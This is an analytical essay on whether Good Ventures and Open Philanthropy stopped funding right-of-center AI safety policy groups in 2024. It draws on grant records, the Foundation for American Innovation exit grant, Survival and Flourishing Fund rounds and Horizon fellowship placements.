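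That last reading explains most of what Moskovitz wrote in June, but not his anger at discovering that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. The discovery would presumably have bothered him even if no one else had found out.

That anger suggests a moral disagreement. The commenter who brought up the Niskanen Center thought the funder objected to racist views among people the rationalist community attracted, not to the right in general. That might explain why Lightcone lost its funding, but Muehlhauser described a type of advocacy, not a set of people. If Good Ventures disliked a conservative think tank's positions on other subjects, the disagreement would be both moral and partisan.

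Limited attention, the reason Good Ventures gave in June, cannot by itself explain why it excluded conservative advocacy groups but not liberal ones. Liberal groups take just as long to vet, so a foundation that excludes only conservative ones must already expect more trouble from them.

The most likely explanation is therefore that Moskovitz and Tuna had little time, felt responsible for whatever their grantees did, and probably expected conservative advocacy to bring them more trouble, or more positions they disliked, than other AI policy work. This is an inference from what Moskovitz said about other grants. An example of Good Ventures refusing a left-leaning AI group on similar grounds would make partisanship less likely to have been one of the reasons, but nobody in these discussions gave one.

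### What a dominant funder owes the field

Jason objected to Good Ventures' silence about the exclusion, not to the exclusion itself. Donors should not have to pay for work that conflicts with their values, he wrote. But when one funder matters so much to a field, he argued, it needs "fairly high transparency" about any niche it will not support, so that other people can adjust. Someone who cared about the neglected niche might decide to earn money and donate it instead of working there, and someone considering a job in the niche would want to know beforehand that the "800-pound gorilla" would not fund it.

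Habryka thought that the silence also distorted behavior among groups that Good Ventures might have been willing to fund. He described a "terrible fog" in which grantees had to guess at the rules, and he expected them to avoid the right altogether to be safe. He also expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a grant's value to drift toward its main donor's opinions wherever those were strong, because staff could not repeatedly disagree with the donor without straining the relationship. If that happened, even an honest statement that few conservative projects met the funding bar would be hard to trust. Habryka offered no example of such drift, and Muehlhauser replied that his colleagues had plenty of disagreements about which grants to recommend.

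Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka put the share at about 95 percent. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share was above 90 percent for the organization as a whole, after discounting money that other donors would have given anyway, but conceded that it might be substantially lower in AI policy. Jason's argument holds at any of these figures, but it is weaker if other donors were ready to step in, as Muehlhauser maintained.

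Besides Moskovitz's wish to avoid arguments over every boundary, there were other reasons to say little. Muehlhauser had described this boundary as fuzzy and liable to shift, so a published rule would have been partly wrong from the start and might soon have become outdated. A public announcement that the largest funder of AI safety would not support some conservative advocacy would probably also have helped anyone who wanted Republicans to distrust the field, though neither man mentioned this.

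These are good reasons not to publish a list of rejected groups or a detailed policy, but weaker reasons to leave Good Ventures out of a post meant to clear up misconceptions about who funded what. Jason was asking for very little, and Muehlhauser supplied it in a sentence once someone had asked. Even then, a person hoping to start a conservative AI policy group at the end of 2024 would have learned only that Good Ventures might refuse to fund it. Muehlhauser advised applying to Open Philanthropy anyway, since other donors had millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, available for such work.

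## Right-leaning grantees on record, and the Foundation for American Innovation

Published grant records settle part of the dispute between Habryka and his critics. Good Ventures funded conservative and libertarian policy work in the United States for years before 2024. It also funded AI safety work at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center group. In July 2024, a month after announcing its exits, it gave FAI what it called an "exit grant".

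### Conservatives on prisons, libertarians on immigration

The most plainly conservative grantee was the American Conservative Union Foundation, which is tied to the American Conservative Union, the host of the annual Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC). The money went to a criminal justice center run by Pat Nolan, a conservative Republican and former California legislator who had served time in prison. The center, later renamed the Nolan Center for Justice, tried to persuade conservative politicians and voters to support criminal justice reform.

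According to Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation — Center for Criminal Justice Reform (2016)*, a program officer asked Nolan for a proposal in 2015, hoping to increase Republican support for reform. The first grant, $200,000 in May 2016, paid mostly for an assistant who would stand in for Nolan with Congress and state officials and keep in touch with people who attended CPAC. Four more grants followed: $206,000 in 2017, $212,000 in 2018, $225,000 in 2019 and $150,000 in 2021. Good Ventures lists the 2021 grant on its site.

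The five grants add up to $993,000, although Fox News reported a total of $612,000 in a 2026 article. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the $130 million that Fox News says Open Philanthropy directed to criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups. Another $530,000 went to Just Liberty, whose constituency included center-right voters. Open Philanthropy expected Republican lawmakers to listen to those voters. But a 501(c)(4) made that grant, so it is weak evidence of what the Good Ventures Foundation itself was willing to fund.

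The Niskanen Center is harder to classify politically. Open Philanthropy described it in 2015 as a new libertarian think tank. Its founder had spent many years at the libertarian Cato Institute, and its immigration analyst had worked for a House Republican. But the center wanted more immigration, a carbon tax and lower military spending, which are not typical Republican positions. Open Philanthropy recommended $360,000 for its immigration work in 2015, $400,000 in 2018 and $200,000 in 2020. These grants are evidence that there was no rule excluding anything "even slightly" right of center, at least in those years, but they show little about the donor's attitude to conservatives.

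Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the grants despite having considered the kinds of risk that Moskovitz would complain about in 2024. They disagreed with some of the American Conservative Union's other positions, but took some comfort from Nolan's assurance that the center operated quite independently. They worried that a grant to Niskanen might free up its other money for causes they considered harmful, and that funding a libertarian group "could conceivably compromise our reputation" among people with different politics.

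Neither group seems to have lost its funding for being on the right. The Nolan grants ended when Open Philanthropy left the field of criminal justice, spinning off its whole program in 2021 as a separate organization, Just Impact, with $50 million in initial funding. Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2018)* predicted little federal progress on immigration over the next few years. Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)* called the last of the three Niskanen grants an "exit grant" that would provide one more year of support.

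### What the Foundation for American Innovation does

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a 501(c)(3) charity with a separate arm called FAI Action. It generally takes no institutional positions, and its staff may contradict one another in public. Its donors are therefore funding a collection of people and projects more than a shared set of positions. This could reassure a donor who dislikes some of those people's views, or worry one who expects to be blamed for all of them.

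Samuel Hammond leads AI policy work at the Foundation for American Innovation and is its chief economist. According to the foundation's *Samuel Hammond*, he previously directed social policy at the Niskanen Center and is still a senior fellow there. Much of his public work concerns how government should respond to technological change. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Hammond (2023) compared AI to the automobile, which had done far more than replace the horse-drawn carriage, and argued that governments risked more by adopting AI too slowly than by adopting it. Hammond (2025) told another House committee in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* that strong federal funding for science was indispensable to American competitiveness. Neither argument is the usual case for AI safety, though someone worried about AI catastrophes could agree with both.

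Hammond and FAI also started a fellowship meant to teach conservatives about AI policy. Scene Wiki, an index of people mentioned on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of the fellowship in its entry *Samuel Hammond* as a six-week program for policy professionals in Washington. The fellowship is Republican outreach by a right-of-center group, so both parts of the dispute about what Good Ventures would fund apply to it.

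The same index mentions that Hammond made a case for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris, framed around existential risk and other effective altruist concerns. This does not appear to explain FAI's loss of support, because Harris did not replace Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate until late July 2024, more than a month after Good Ventures had announced its exits.

### The 2023 grant and the exit grant

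In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for FAI's "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety", a grant that Good Ventures lists on its site. The grant was about 0.1 percent of what Good Ventures spent that year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. If the June 2024 exits included FAI, it would have accounted for very little of the 5 percent of annual giving that Good Ventures said the exits affected.

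Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* lists a second grant to FAI, of $423,500, awarded in July 2024. Its stated purpose was the same as the first grant's, and Open Philanthropy added that it would provide "operational support". A copy of several funders' grant databases that Longterm Wiki held in April 2026 lists no third grant from Open Philanthropy to FAI, but the copy could be incomplete.

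This is much firmer evidence than anything in the forum discussions. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but not whether it had ever funded any. Good Ventures had funded such advocacy, and it arranged to stop at about the time of the June announcement. FAI would also have been an obvious example for Muehlhauser to give of a right-of-center AI group that Good Ventures supported, except that its latest grant was meant to end that support.

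The grant's description gives no reason for Good Ventures' departure. The label "exit grant" has no political meaning by itself, since it was also used for Niskanen four years earlier. The money gave FAI time to adjust, a gentler way to end a relationship than letting a grant expire.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also named FAI in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, where he listed "many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation" among the categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He was writing in a personal capacity after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he warned that the categories were his own. The exit grant confirms his example but not his claim of "many", and he named no other think tank.

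Todd's list had a separate category for organizations that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar. He did not put FAI there, so he evidently believed that Good Ventures had dropped it because of the kind of organization it was. He didn't say how he knew, though as a recommender in a grant round that considered FAI, he was in a good position to hear. FAI does not appear to have commented publicly on losing the support.

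### Who else paid for FAI's work

FAI had another AI safety funder before Good Ventures left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $189,000 for it in the second half of 2023, $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, all from Jaan Tallinn. The 2024 and 2025 grants totaled about $1.3 million, more than the $976,000 FAI received from Good Ventures in two grants. In 2026 FAI received another $254,000 from Tallinn and, after Good Ventures had become more open to right-leaning groups, $785,000 from Moskovitz through the same process.

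Tallinn may have been filling the gap Good Ventures left. The larger grants could also mean that FAI's AI work was growing and the Survival and Flourishing Fund liked it. In that case, FAI might have received money from both donors had Good Ventures stayed. The fund's grants were for general support, so the amounts do not show how much FAI spent on AI.

FAI also had donors with no particular interest in AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million in 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation*, Hewlett gave general support in connection with FAI's efforts to strengthen Congress. FAI was therefore much less likely than the Center for AI Policy to close when one AI safety donor left. Its AI projects were less secure, since Packard's money was for something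 else. Todd thought Hammond's fellowship could use more funding to take additional fellows.

### The search for a counterexample

Before the exit grant entered the argument, people had been looking for any grant that would prove Habryka wrong. Civita, the Norwegian think tank, was a poor counterexample, because a donor could fund it while refusing every conservative AI group in the United States. A grant in Oslo does not associate Moskovitz with the Republican Party or upset Democrats in Washington, and a Norwegian conservative may hold views that would be unremarkable among American Democrats. The grant also concerned foreign aid, which Open Philanthropy already wanted to promote.

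Habryka made a more systematic check in autumn 2024. He gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January and asked it to identify any to right-of-center policy groups in the United States. It found none. Another participant wondered whether it would also miss left-of-center groups, so Habryka asked it to look for those. It identified 11 of the 151 grants, worth about 4 percent of the money.

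In its second answer, the model applied its labels loosely. The grants it classed as left-of-center included two to groups that want more housing built, a cause with supporters in both parties, and $2.5 million to a trade association for plant-based foods. It also counted work to promote foreign aid in South Korea and Japan, although Habryka had ruled out Civita because it was foreign. The participant who had suggested the question pointed out that the model seemed to treat animal welfare and global health as left-wing in themselves. Habryka was not impressed either, and thought a closer look at the AI grants might turn up some that leaned left.

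The model also failed to report the FAI grant. Open Philanthropy may not have published it yet, since the latest grants the model cited in its second answer were from June. If it had, the model missed it, which would be easy to do in a list of names because "Foundation for American Innovation" doesn't indicate a party. The grant complicates both sides' arguments, because Good Ventures did fund a right-of-center group in 2024, but the money was meant as an exit grant.

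Even an accurate search would have needed earlier years for comparison, and nobody in the discussion had counted the grants in those years. Between 2015 and 2023, the American Conservative Union Foundation, Niskanen and FAI received nine grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, an average of one a year, with none in 2022. If such grants came at random at that rate, about 37 percent of years would have none, so a year without one would be weak evidence of a new policy. It would be stronger evidence if the true rate were higher, which it may well be, because these are only the groups that people brought up in the argument or that surfaced later. Habryka cautioned that so little time had passed since the shift that the absence of counterexamples did not mean much.

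### Refused, expired or never proposed

A group's absence from the list is almost uninformative if it has never had a grant. It may never have applied, its proposal may have been weak, or another donor may have funded it. A past grantee's disappearance is somewhat more informative, but a grant can run out, or the whole program can end, as happened with criminal justice.

The hardest of these explanations to rule out is that few right-of-center projects merited funding. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, said that after years of searching, his team had found only a few right-of-center opportunities good enough to recommend, and had consistently helped them find funding. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do this work well, partly because of choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He also knew of one or two projects that had found funding even though,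 in his view, Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had considered those projects weak even after counting their right-of-center position in their favor.

Both men could be right. If people expect the largest funder to refuse conservative AI groups, fewer will start one, and its adviser's staff can then truthfully report that they see few good proposals. Neither man named the projects he had in mind, so outsiders cannot check whether the staff judged them fairly.

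FAI is a better test because Open Philanthropy had already judged its AI safety work worth funding in 2023. Good Ventures labeled the July 2024 grant as an exit, so the support did not simply lapse. The staff could have been disappointed by the first year's results, but the timing, Muehlhauser's description of what Good Ventures would not fund, and Todd's decision to list FAI apart from the groups below the funding bar all suggest otherwise. Good Ventures most likely dropped FAI because of the kind of group it was. The grant record doesn't show whether the objection was to its politics, its advocacy or the trouble that either might cause.

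## What exclusion cost: the 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund round

FAI had other donors when Good Ventures left. A newer or smaller group might not, and its prospects would depend on what the remaining donors could afford. The best evidence about this comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round, in which several groups that Good Ventures had dropped won money. Todd, who helped allocate the money, later estimated how much harder fundraising had become for such groups.

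### How the round worked

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million, according to its *Application Announcement* (2024). Applications closed on July 1, only 17 days after Berger announced the exits. Applicants also had to request a "speculation grant", a quick early payment that any member of a panel could approve alone.

*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), describes the rest of the process. Groups that won at least $10,000 in speculation grants went forward to twelve "recommenders", including Mowshowitz. For each group, a recommender entered how valuable another dollar would be at different levels of funding. A recommender might, for example, rate a think tank's first $100,000 very highly and everything after that at almost nothing. Jaan Tallinn, the donor, decided how much money each recommender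 would control. Software then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the group that person currently valued most, until the money ran out. A group therefore does better with one or two enthusiastic champions than with mild approval from everybody.

The recommenders had very little time for well over 100 applications. Zvi read most of them once, and even the promising ones mostly got no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or he could verify a big accomplishment himself, and he admitted that this favored insiders. Muehlhauser had said that most people in AI policy had left-leaning networks, so a conservative founder probably knew fewer people who could vouch for a new project. That would be a disadvantage even if no recommender minded the founder's politics.

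The Survival and Flourishing Fund worried that panels seeking bipartisan agreement might neglect values championed mainly by one political side. It therefore added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, with three recommenders each, alongside a Main Track with six. It stressed that neither new track was meant to support the right or the left in general. FAI did not depend on the two new tracks, since about three-quarters of its $518,000 came from the Main Track, where Todd sat.

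The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists about 80 recipients and $19.01 million in recommended grants. Because some speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations, the expected total was $19.86 million, almost $5 million above the top of the original range. The Main and Freedom Tracks both went over budget.

Todd attributed the extra spending to the number of good opportunities. Good Ventures' exits were one reason there were so many, but some of the increase would have happened even if Good Ventures had dropped nobody. When Zvi last served as a recommender, in 2021, he could fund everything he thought was good. In 2024 he found more than twice as many applications, of higher quality, and nearly every group wanted to expand.

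### Todd's estimates

Todd published his estimates on December 21, 2024. Besides Republican-leaning think tanks, he listed three categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- "post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth
- the rationality community, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- outreach to high-school students, such as the program Non-Trivial

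He added a looser list of work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for other reasons. It included think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by Americans, political campaigns, nuclear security, and groups Open Philanthropy had judged below its funding bar.

Todd then said that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many of the groups in his categories had been able to reach only about 25 percent of the available money. He estimated that these groups had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

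He did not explain how he got from "more than half" to 25 percent. If Good Ventures supplied 55 percent of the money, 45 percent would remain. An excluded group would be limited to 25 percent only if Good Ventures' share was closer to 75 percent or many of the other donors were out of reach too. Todd did say that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80 percent of their funding from it, so a 75 percent share is plausible.

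In his estimate of the funding bar, Todd probably meant that an eligible group could go to Good Ventures with a project that just met its bar, while an excluded group had to meet the Survival and Flourishing Fund's bar, which was higher because so many good applicants were competing for much less money. The fund's rules did not penalize groups for having lost Good Ventures as a funder, and Zvi deliberately gave extra weight to groups that he thought would struggle to raise money elsewhere.

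These are one person's estimates for all the excluded categories together, not for right-leaning groups specifically. They may also cover Todd's second list, since he wrote only of "these categories". Some categories fared better than others. In replies to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities said it had raised some replacement money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments. Leaf, the high-school program, was short of money and knew of no funder that had stepped in. A conservative think tank could have had an easier or harder time than Todd's range implies.

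Within AI safety, Lightcone Infrastructure published the most detailed account of its finances. Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the organization expected to spend about $3 million over the next year and had about $200,000 in the bank. He said most of its past funders could no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with cost-effectiveness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $513,500, enough to cover about two months of Lightcone's expected spending.

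In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders had found the group highly effective. Zvi disclosed his long-standing ties to Lightcone. Good Ventures was not the only cause of Lightcone's shortfall, since Zvi also wrote that FTX had sued Lightcone, which made it very hard for the group to raise money until the two sides settled, and that the settlement itself was expensive.

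The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) also lists groups that could have used more money, based on a simulation of what the recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $10 million. FAI would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $180,000 from an extra $10 million. The Center for AI Safety, which according to Todd was getting no money from Open Philanthropy, would have received $320,000 or $640,000. MATS, a research training program that Open Philanthropy did support, would have received $220,000 or $440,000.

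Eligible groups therefore had funding gaps as well as excluded ones, and the one clearly right-of-center group on the list was not among the top priorities. Todd cautioned that recommenders had put less thought into this margin, so the exact amounts don't mean much. He suggested FAI's AI fellowship as a reasonable use of more money but expected each additional fellow to add less than the last.

### A project worth twice the ordinary bar

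An example shows how the share of money open to a group relates to the bar it faces. Suppose donors have 100 units of money for AI safety. If every group could apply for all of it, the last project funded would produce 1 unit of benefit per unit spent, which is the ordinary bar. A right-of-center group with a project that costs 1 unit and would produce 2 units of benefit would easily get funded if all 100 units were open to it.

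Now suppose that one donor controls 75 of the units and will not fund this group or several other kinds of group. The group can apply for the remaining 25, but so can everyone else. Suppose the groups that the big donor does support take 5 of them, because it does not cover their whole budgets, leaving 20. If the other excluded groups have better projects costing 15 units in total, 5 units are left and this group gets its money. If those better projects cost 25 units, the money runs out first and this group's project goes unfunded, although it is twice as good as the weakest projects that the big donor is paying for.

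Todd's range includes both outcomes, since a project worth 2 clears a bar of 1.5 but not 3. Groups with access to a quarter of the money do not necessarily face a bar four times as high. In the example, if the excluded groups had only 10 units' worth of good projects, 20 units would cover them all and their bar would not rise.

Excluding a group can reduce the total benefit even when the group finds other money. Suppose its project would produce 2 units of benefit. If the project fails, the big donor spends the money it saved on something at the ordinary bar, which produces 1 unit, so the net loss is 1. If the group instead gets its money from the smaller pool, where the bar is 1.5, it displaces another project worth 1.5. The big donor's saved money still produces only 1, so the net loss is 0.5. That loss falls on whichever group came just below the smaller pool's bar. Tallinn's support for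 FAI is good evidence that FAI could replace Good Ventures' funding, but another group may have missed out as a result.

The example assumes that the smaller donors have a fixed budget, which was not quite true. Tallinn gave more than planned when the applications turned out to be good. Richard Ngo replied to Todd that the post had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so he could donate quickly. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and the fund did grow, allocating $34.33 million in 2025 according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). When donors give more, the higher funding bar falls, though perhaps too late for a group with two months of cash.

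### Scarce money or scarce projects

Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog a month before Todd's post, did not think right-of-center groups were in this position, because he believed that millions of dollars were available for good projects and that such projects were scarcer than funding.

This is compatible with Todd's estimates. The example treated the 25 open units as a single pool, but some donors might have wanted to support conservative work specifically. If those donors held 5 of the units, and right-of-center groups had only 2 units' worth of projects above the ordinary bar, all of those projects would be funded. The bar could still be two or three times higher for Lightcone or for research on digital sentience.

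Habryka doubted that the other donors were so ready to pay. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that they declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and Habryka inferred that losing Good Ventures meant a large reduction in funding. That inference is weaker than it seems, because a group needs only some of the donors to agree. If five donors each decline 70 percent of proposals and decide independently, at least one of them will accept about 83 percent of the proposals. The true figure would be lower because real donors share advisers and tastes, and one donor may not cover a whole budget. Habryka guessed that most projects Open Philanthropy liked but could not send to Good Ventures went unfunded, though he would not be very surprised if 60 percent of them were funded.

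He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy considers whether any donor might be interested before it decides to investigate a proposal. Muehlhauser's statement that his team had "consistently been able to help such work find funding" may therefore leave out good projects that the staff dropped early.

Habryka's main answer was that the funders were partly responsible for the shortage of projects, because Muehlhauser's team did not know the right people and Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged founders. Someone deciding whether to leave a conservative think tank to work on AI risk has to consider who will pay for the third year as well as the first. If the largest donor is unavailable, some people will reasonably stay where they are.

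The length of Muehlhauser's search counts against the second part. His team began looking well before the June 2024 exits, and Good Ventures was still willing to fund FAI in 2023. Unless the exclusion began much earlier than the record suggests, it cannot explain why the search went badly in the early years. The first part, about who the staff knew, could apply to the whole period, because a team that looks for grantees through a mostly left-leaning field will miss some conservatives, whatever its donor allows.

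Muehlhauser's position seems more likely to be right for groups that already existed. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) found other money, and its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) reports that it significantly increased its staff and revenue in 2025. Habryka's argument is mostly about groups that did not exist yet, and FAI's success is weak evidence about those.

### Was it 95 percent?

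Habryka claimed that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser denied this. If Habryka was right, Open Philanthropy's other donors gave too little to replace the funding an excluded group lost.

Muehlhauser replied with an example of outside money, almost certainly the Lead Exposure Action Fund, judging by the figures Habryka used in response. Open Philanthropy reported that this fund, which fights lead poisoning, had raised $104 million to spend over four years. Habryka counted about 20 percent of it as Good Ventures' own money, which left roughly $20 million a year. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for that, reasoning that other people had helped and that the donors' interests had largely determined the choice of cause. That came to $10 million a year, compared with about $600 million from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy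 would need three such projects every year to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95 percent, and Habryka did not think they existed.

Open Philanthropy's later figures support Muehlhauser if the claim is taken literally. Coefficient Giving says that in 2024 it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Using Habryka's figure of $600 million for Good Ventures, its share was about 86 percent, close to the 85 percent implied by the organization's annual review. But Habryka had offered to bet only that the share was above 90 percent after adjusting for credit. If Open Philanthropy gets half the credit for the $100 million, Good Ventures' share rises to 92 percent, and Habryka would win the bet even though his central estimate of 95 percent was too high. That estimate would be about right if the $100 million includes several years of pledges to the lead fund.

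The answer matters less for a conservative group than the heated argument suggests. Money for lead poisoning would not have gone to a Washington think tank anyway, and Habryka had already conceded that his figure might not hold for AI policy. His figure also leaves out donors who did not rely on Open Philanthropy's advice, such as Tallinn, who was the most important alternative for FAI. Todd's rough estimate of 25 percent is a better guide to what an excluded group could reach, because it covers all the philanthropic money in the field.

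### What would settle it

Open Philanthropy could resolve much of the disagreement from its own files. It would need to find out how many right-of-center proposals its staff thought were good enough, how many of those found a donor, how long that took, and how many proposals the staff dropped early because no donor seemed likely. Muehlhauser was right that money was not the constraint if nearly all the good proposals were funded within a few months, but wrong if there were several strong ones that no donor would fund. Donors' accounts would help too, since money set aside for conservative work that could not be spent would be hard to reconcile with a shortage of funds.

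If Habryka was right that the staff did not know the people involved, the staff's own ratings might be part of the problem. Outside reviewers, including some conservatives, could rate the same proposals without knowing what the staff had decided. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly has recommenders rate proposals, but it publishes a list of winners and not of the applicants it turned down. Among the roughly 80 winners in 2024, FAI is the only one that is clearly a right-of-center US group working on AI policy. Todd wrote that Good Ventures dropped "many" Republican-leaning think tanks. If so, most of them either did not apply to the fund, the most obvious alternative, or applied and were turned down, and the published list doesn't show which.

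Founders who never applied are harder to find. Someone could ask people in conservative policy circles who had considered starting an AI group what stopped them, and whether they had heard of Good Ventures' position. Few people outside the field would have heard of it before November 2024. Application numbers would also be informative, especially if they rose after a large donor became more welcoming. But Republicans won the White House and Congress in November 2024, which gave people a good reason to start such groups whoever funded them. A rise would support Habryka's account more strongly if the new founders said they had held back earlier because of funding.

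## Republican outreach by nonpartisan grantees

Nonpartisan groups do much of the work of explaining AI risk to Republicans, and Good Ventures does not appear to have stopped funding that work. In the November 2024 exchange about right-of-center advocacy, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures "can and does directly fund" plenty of work that engages with the right, such as the Horizon fellowship. He expected its grantees to do more of this once Republicans controlled the White House and Congress.

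Muehlhauser had also written that "almost all the work we fund in the U.S." was nonpartisan or bipartisan and reached policymakers in both parties. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he acknowledged that his team still used "fund" inconsistently, to mean either paying for work or recommending it, so other donors may have paid for some of this work. A group can also be nonpartisan, in the sense of staying out of election campaigns, without talking to many Republicans.

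### Where Horizon's fellows work

Horizon is the best example to check because journalists have counted some of its placements. Open Philanthropy incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), most fellows have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. They train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers, then talk to potential hosts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for a year or two, and in 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Offices of either party therefore have a reason to host a fellow, whatever they think of Horizon's donors.

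Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found Horizon fellows working for two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the organization did not direct fellows to particular offices. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that it had not played an active role in placing them, even while it was incubating the program.

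By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also hosted fellows. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted one. While the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

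Horizon's placements could have split nine to six toward Republicans without the program favoring them. If each of the 15 placements had been a coin toss, Republicans would have received nine or more about 30 percent of the time. Ambitious fellows might also prefer offices in the majority, and Republicans controlled the House from 2023 and the Senate from 2025. But the split is hard to reconcile with a program that avoids the right. TechCongress, a comparable fellowship, places equal numbers of fellows with each party, and Horizon has come reasonably close to that by letting fellows and hosts choose.

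The *Examiner*'s count is a running total, so it doesn't show whether Republican placements rose after the 2024 election. There seem to be no published figures by party for 2025 or 2026 alone. In an early 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was placing another 35 that year, its largest class yet. The institute did not break down either number by party. Most of the 80 must have worked outside the 15 congressional offices in the *Examiner*'s count.

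### What Good Ventures was willing to support

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding profile based on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent, in a single grant dated 2023. The next two funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money from other donors, whose names do not appear in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna may therefore have given more than 39 percent.

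This was a large grant to a program whose fellows could end up in almost any Republican office. Moskovitz felt responsible for what grantees did, so making the grant despite that risk is good evidence against a general aversion to Republican outreach. But the grant came before the June 2024 exits. The main evidence that Good Ventures still supported such work afterwards is Muehlhauser's statement, which is credible because his job was to recommend these grants.

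Horizon's outreach is also about as uncontroversial as Republican outreach can be, because the host decides what the fellow works on and Horizon takes no policy positions. Habryka thought Horizon had succeeded with Open Philanthropy in large part because it looked professional, made no public statements and would, he guessed, go along with almost any request about messaging. He expected a more outspoken group with a similar mission to have a harder time getting money, though a competent one probably still could. Zwetsloot described the relationship quite differently, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had always worked independently of Open Philanthropy and that it refused money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship.

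Good Ventures' support for Horizon is weak evidence of how it would treat a nonpartisan group that lobbied Republicans with openly conservative arguments. No one in the 2024 discussions gave an example of Good Ventures funding or refusing such a group.

### How a grantee might be deterred

Habryka expected even the groups that Good Ventures still funded to avoid engaging with the right, because they "might just lose all of their funding" if they did.

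Suppose that a nonpartisan group spends $2 million a year and gets half of it from Good Ventures. A conservative think tank proposes a joint event. The group's director has heard that Moskovitz dislikes right-coded associations, but Good Ventures has not published a rule, and the director is reluctant to ask in case the question itself causes concern. If the director thinks the event carries a 10 percent chance of losing the grant, its expected cost is $100,000, which is more than most events are worth, so the group declines. It would decline even if the director's fear were completely unfounded. Nobody at Good Ventures asked the group to turn down the event, and the people there may never find out that it did.

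The argument depends heavily on the assumption that one conservative partner could endanger a group's whole grant. If Good Ventures would only decline to pay for the event, the group could find $20,000 elsewhere and go ahead. When Open Philanthropy staff described the June exits to Habryka, they said roughly that a group doing excluded work would lose its whole grant, with occasional exceptions when that work was only a small part of what the group did. But Habryka was describing groups such as Lightcone, and he gave no example of a nonpartisan policy group that had lost its funding over a conservative partner.

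His concession that explicitly bipartisan work could still get money also weakens the argument. A director who knew this would have much less to fear from a joint event, at least if the group also worked with Democrats. Muehlhauser's public support for work with conservative audiences should have been reassuring too, but his vague confirmation of the exclusion could have made a nervous director more cautious.

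### What grantees have said and done

No grantee appears to have publicly confirmed or specifically denied that it gave up a conservative partner, or avoided Republicans, to protect its funding from Good Ventures. This silence is hard to interpret because a group that was afraid of its main donor would have good reason not to say so.

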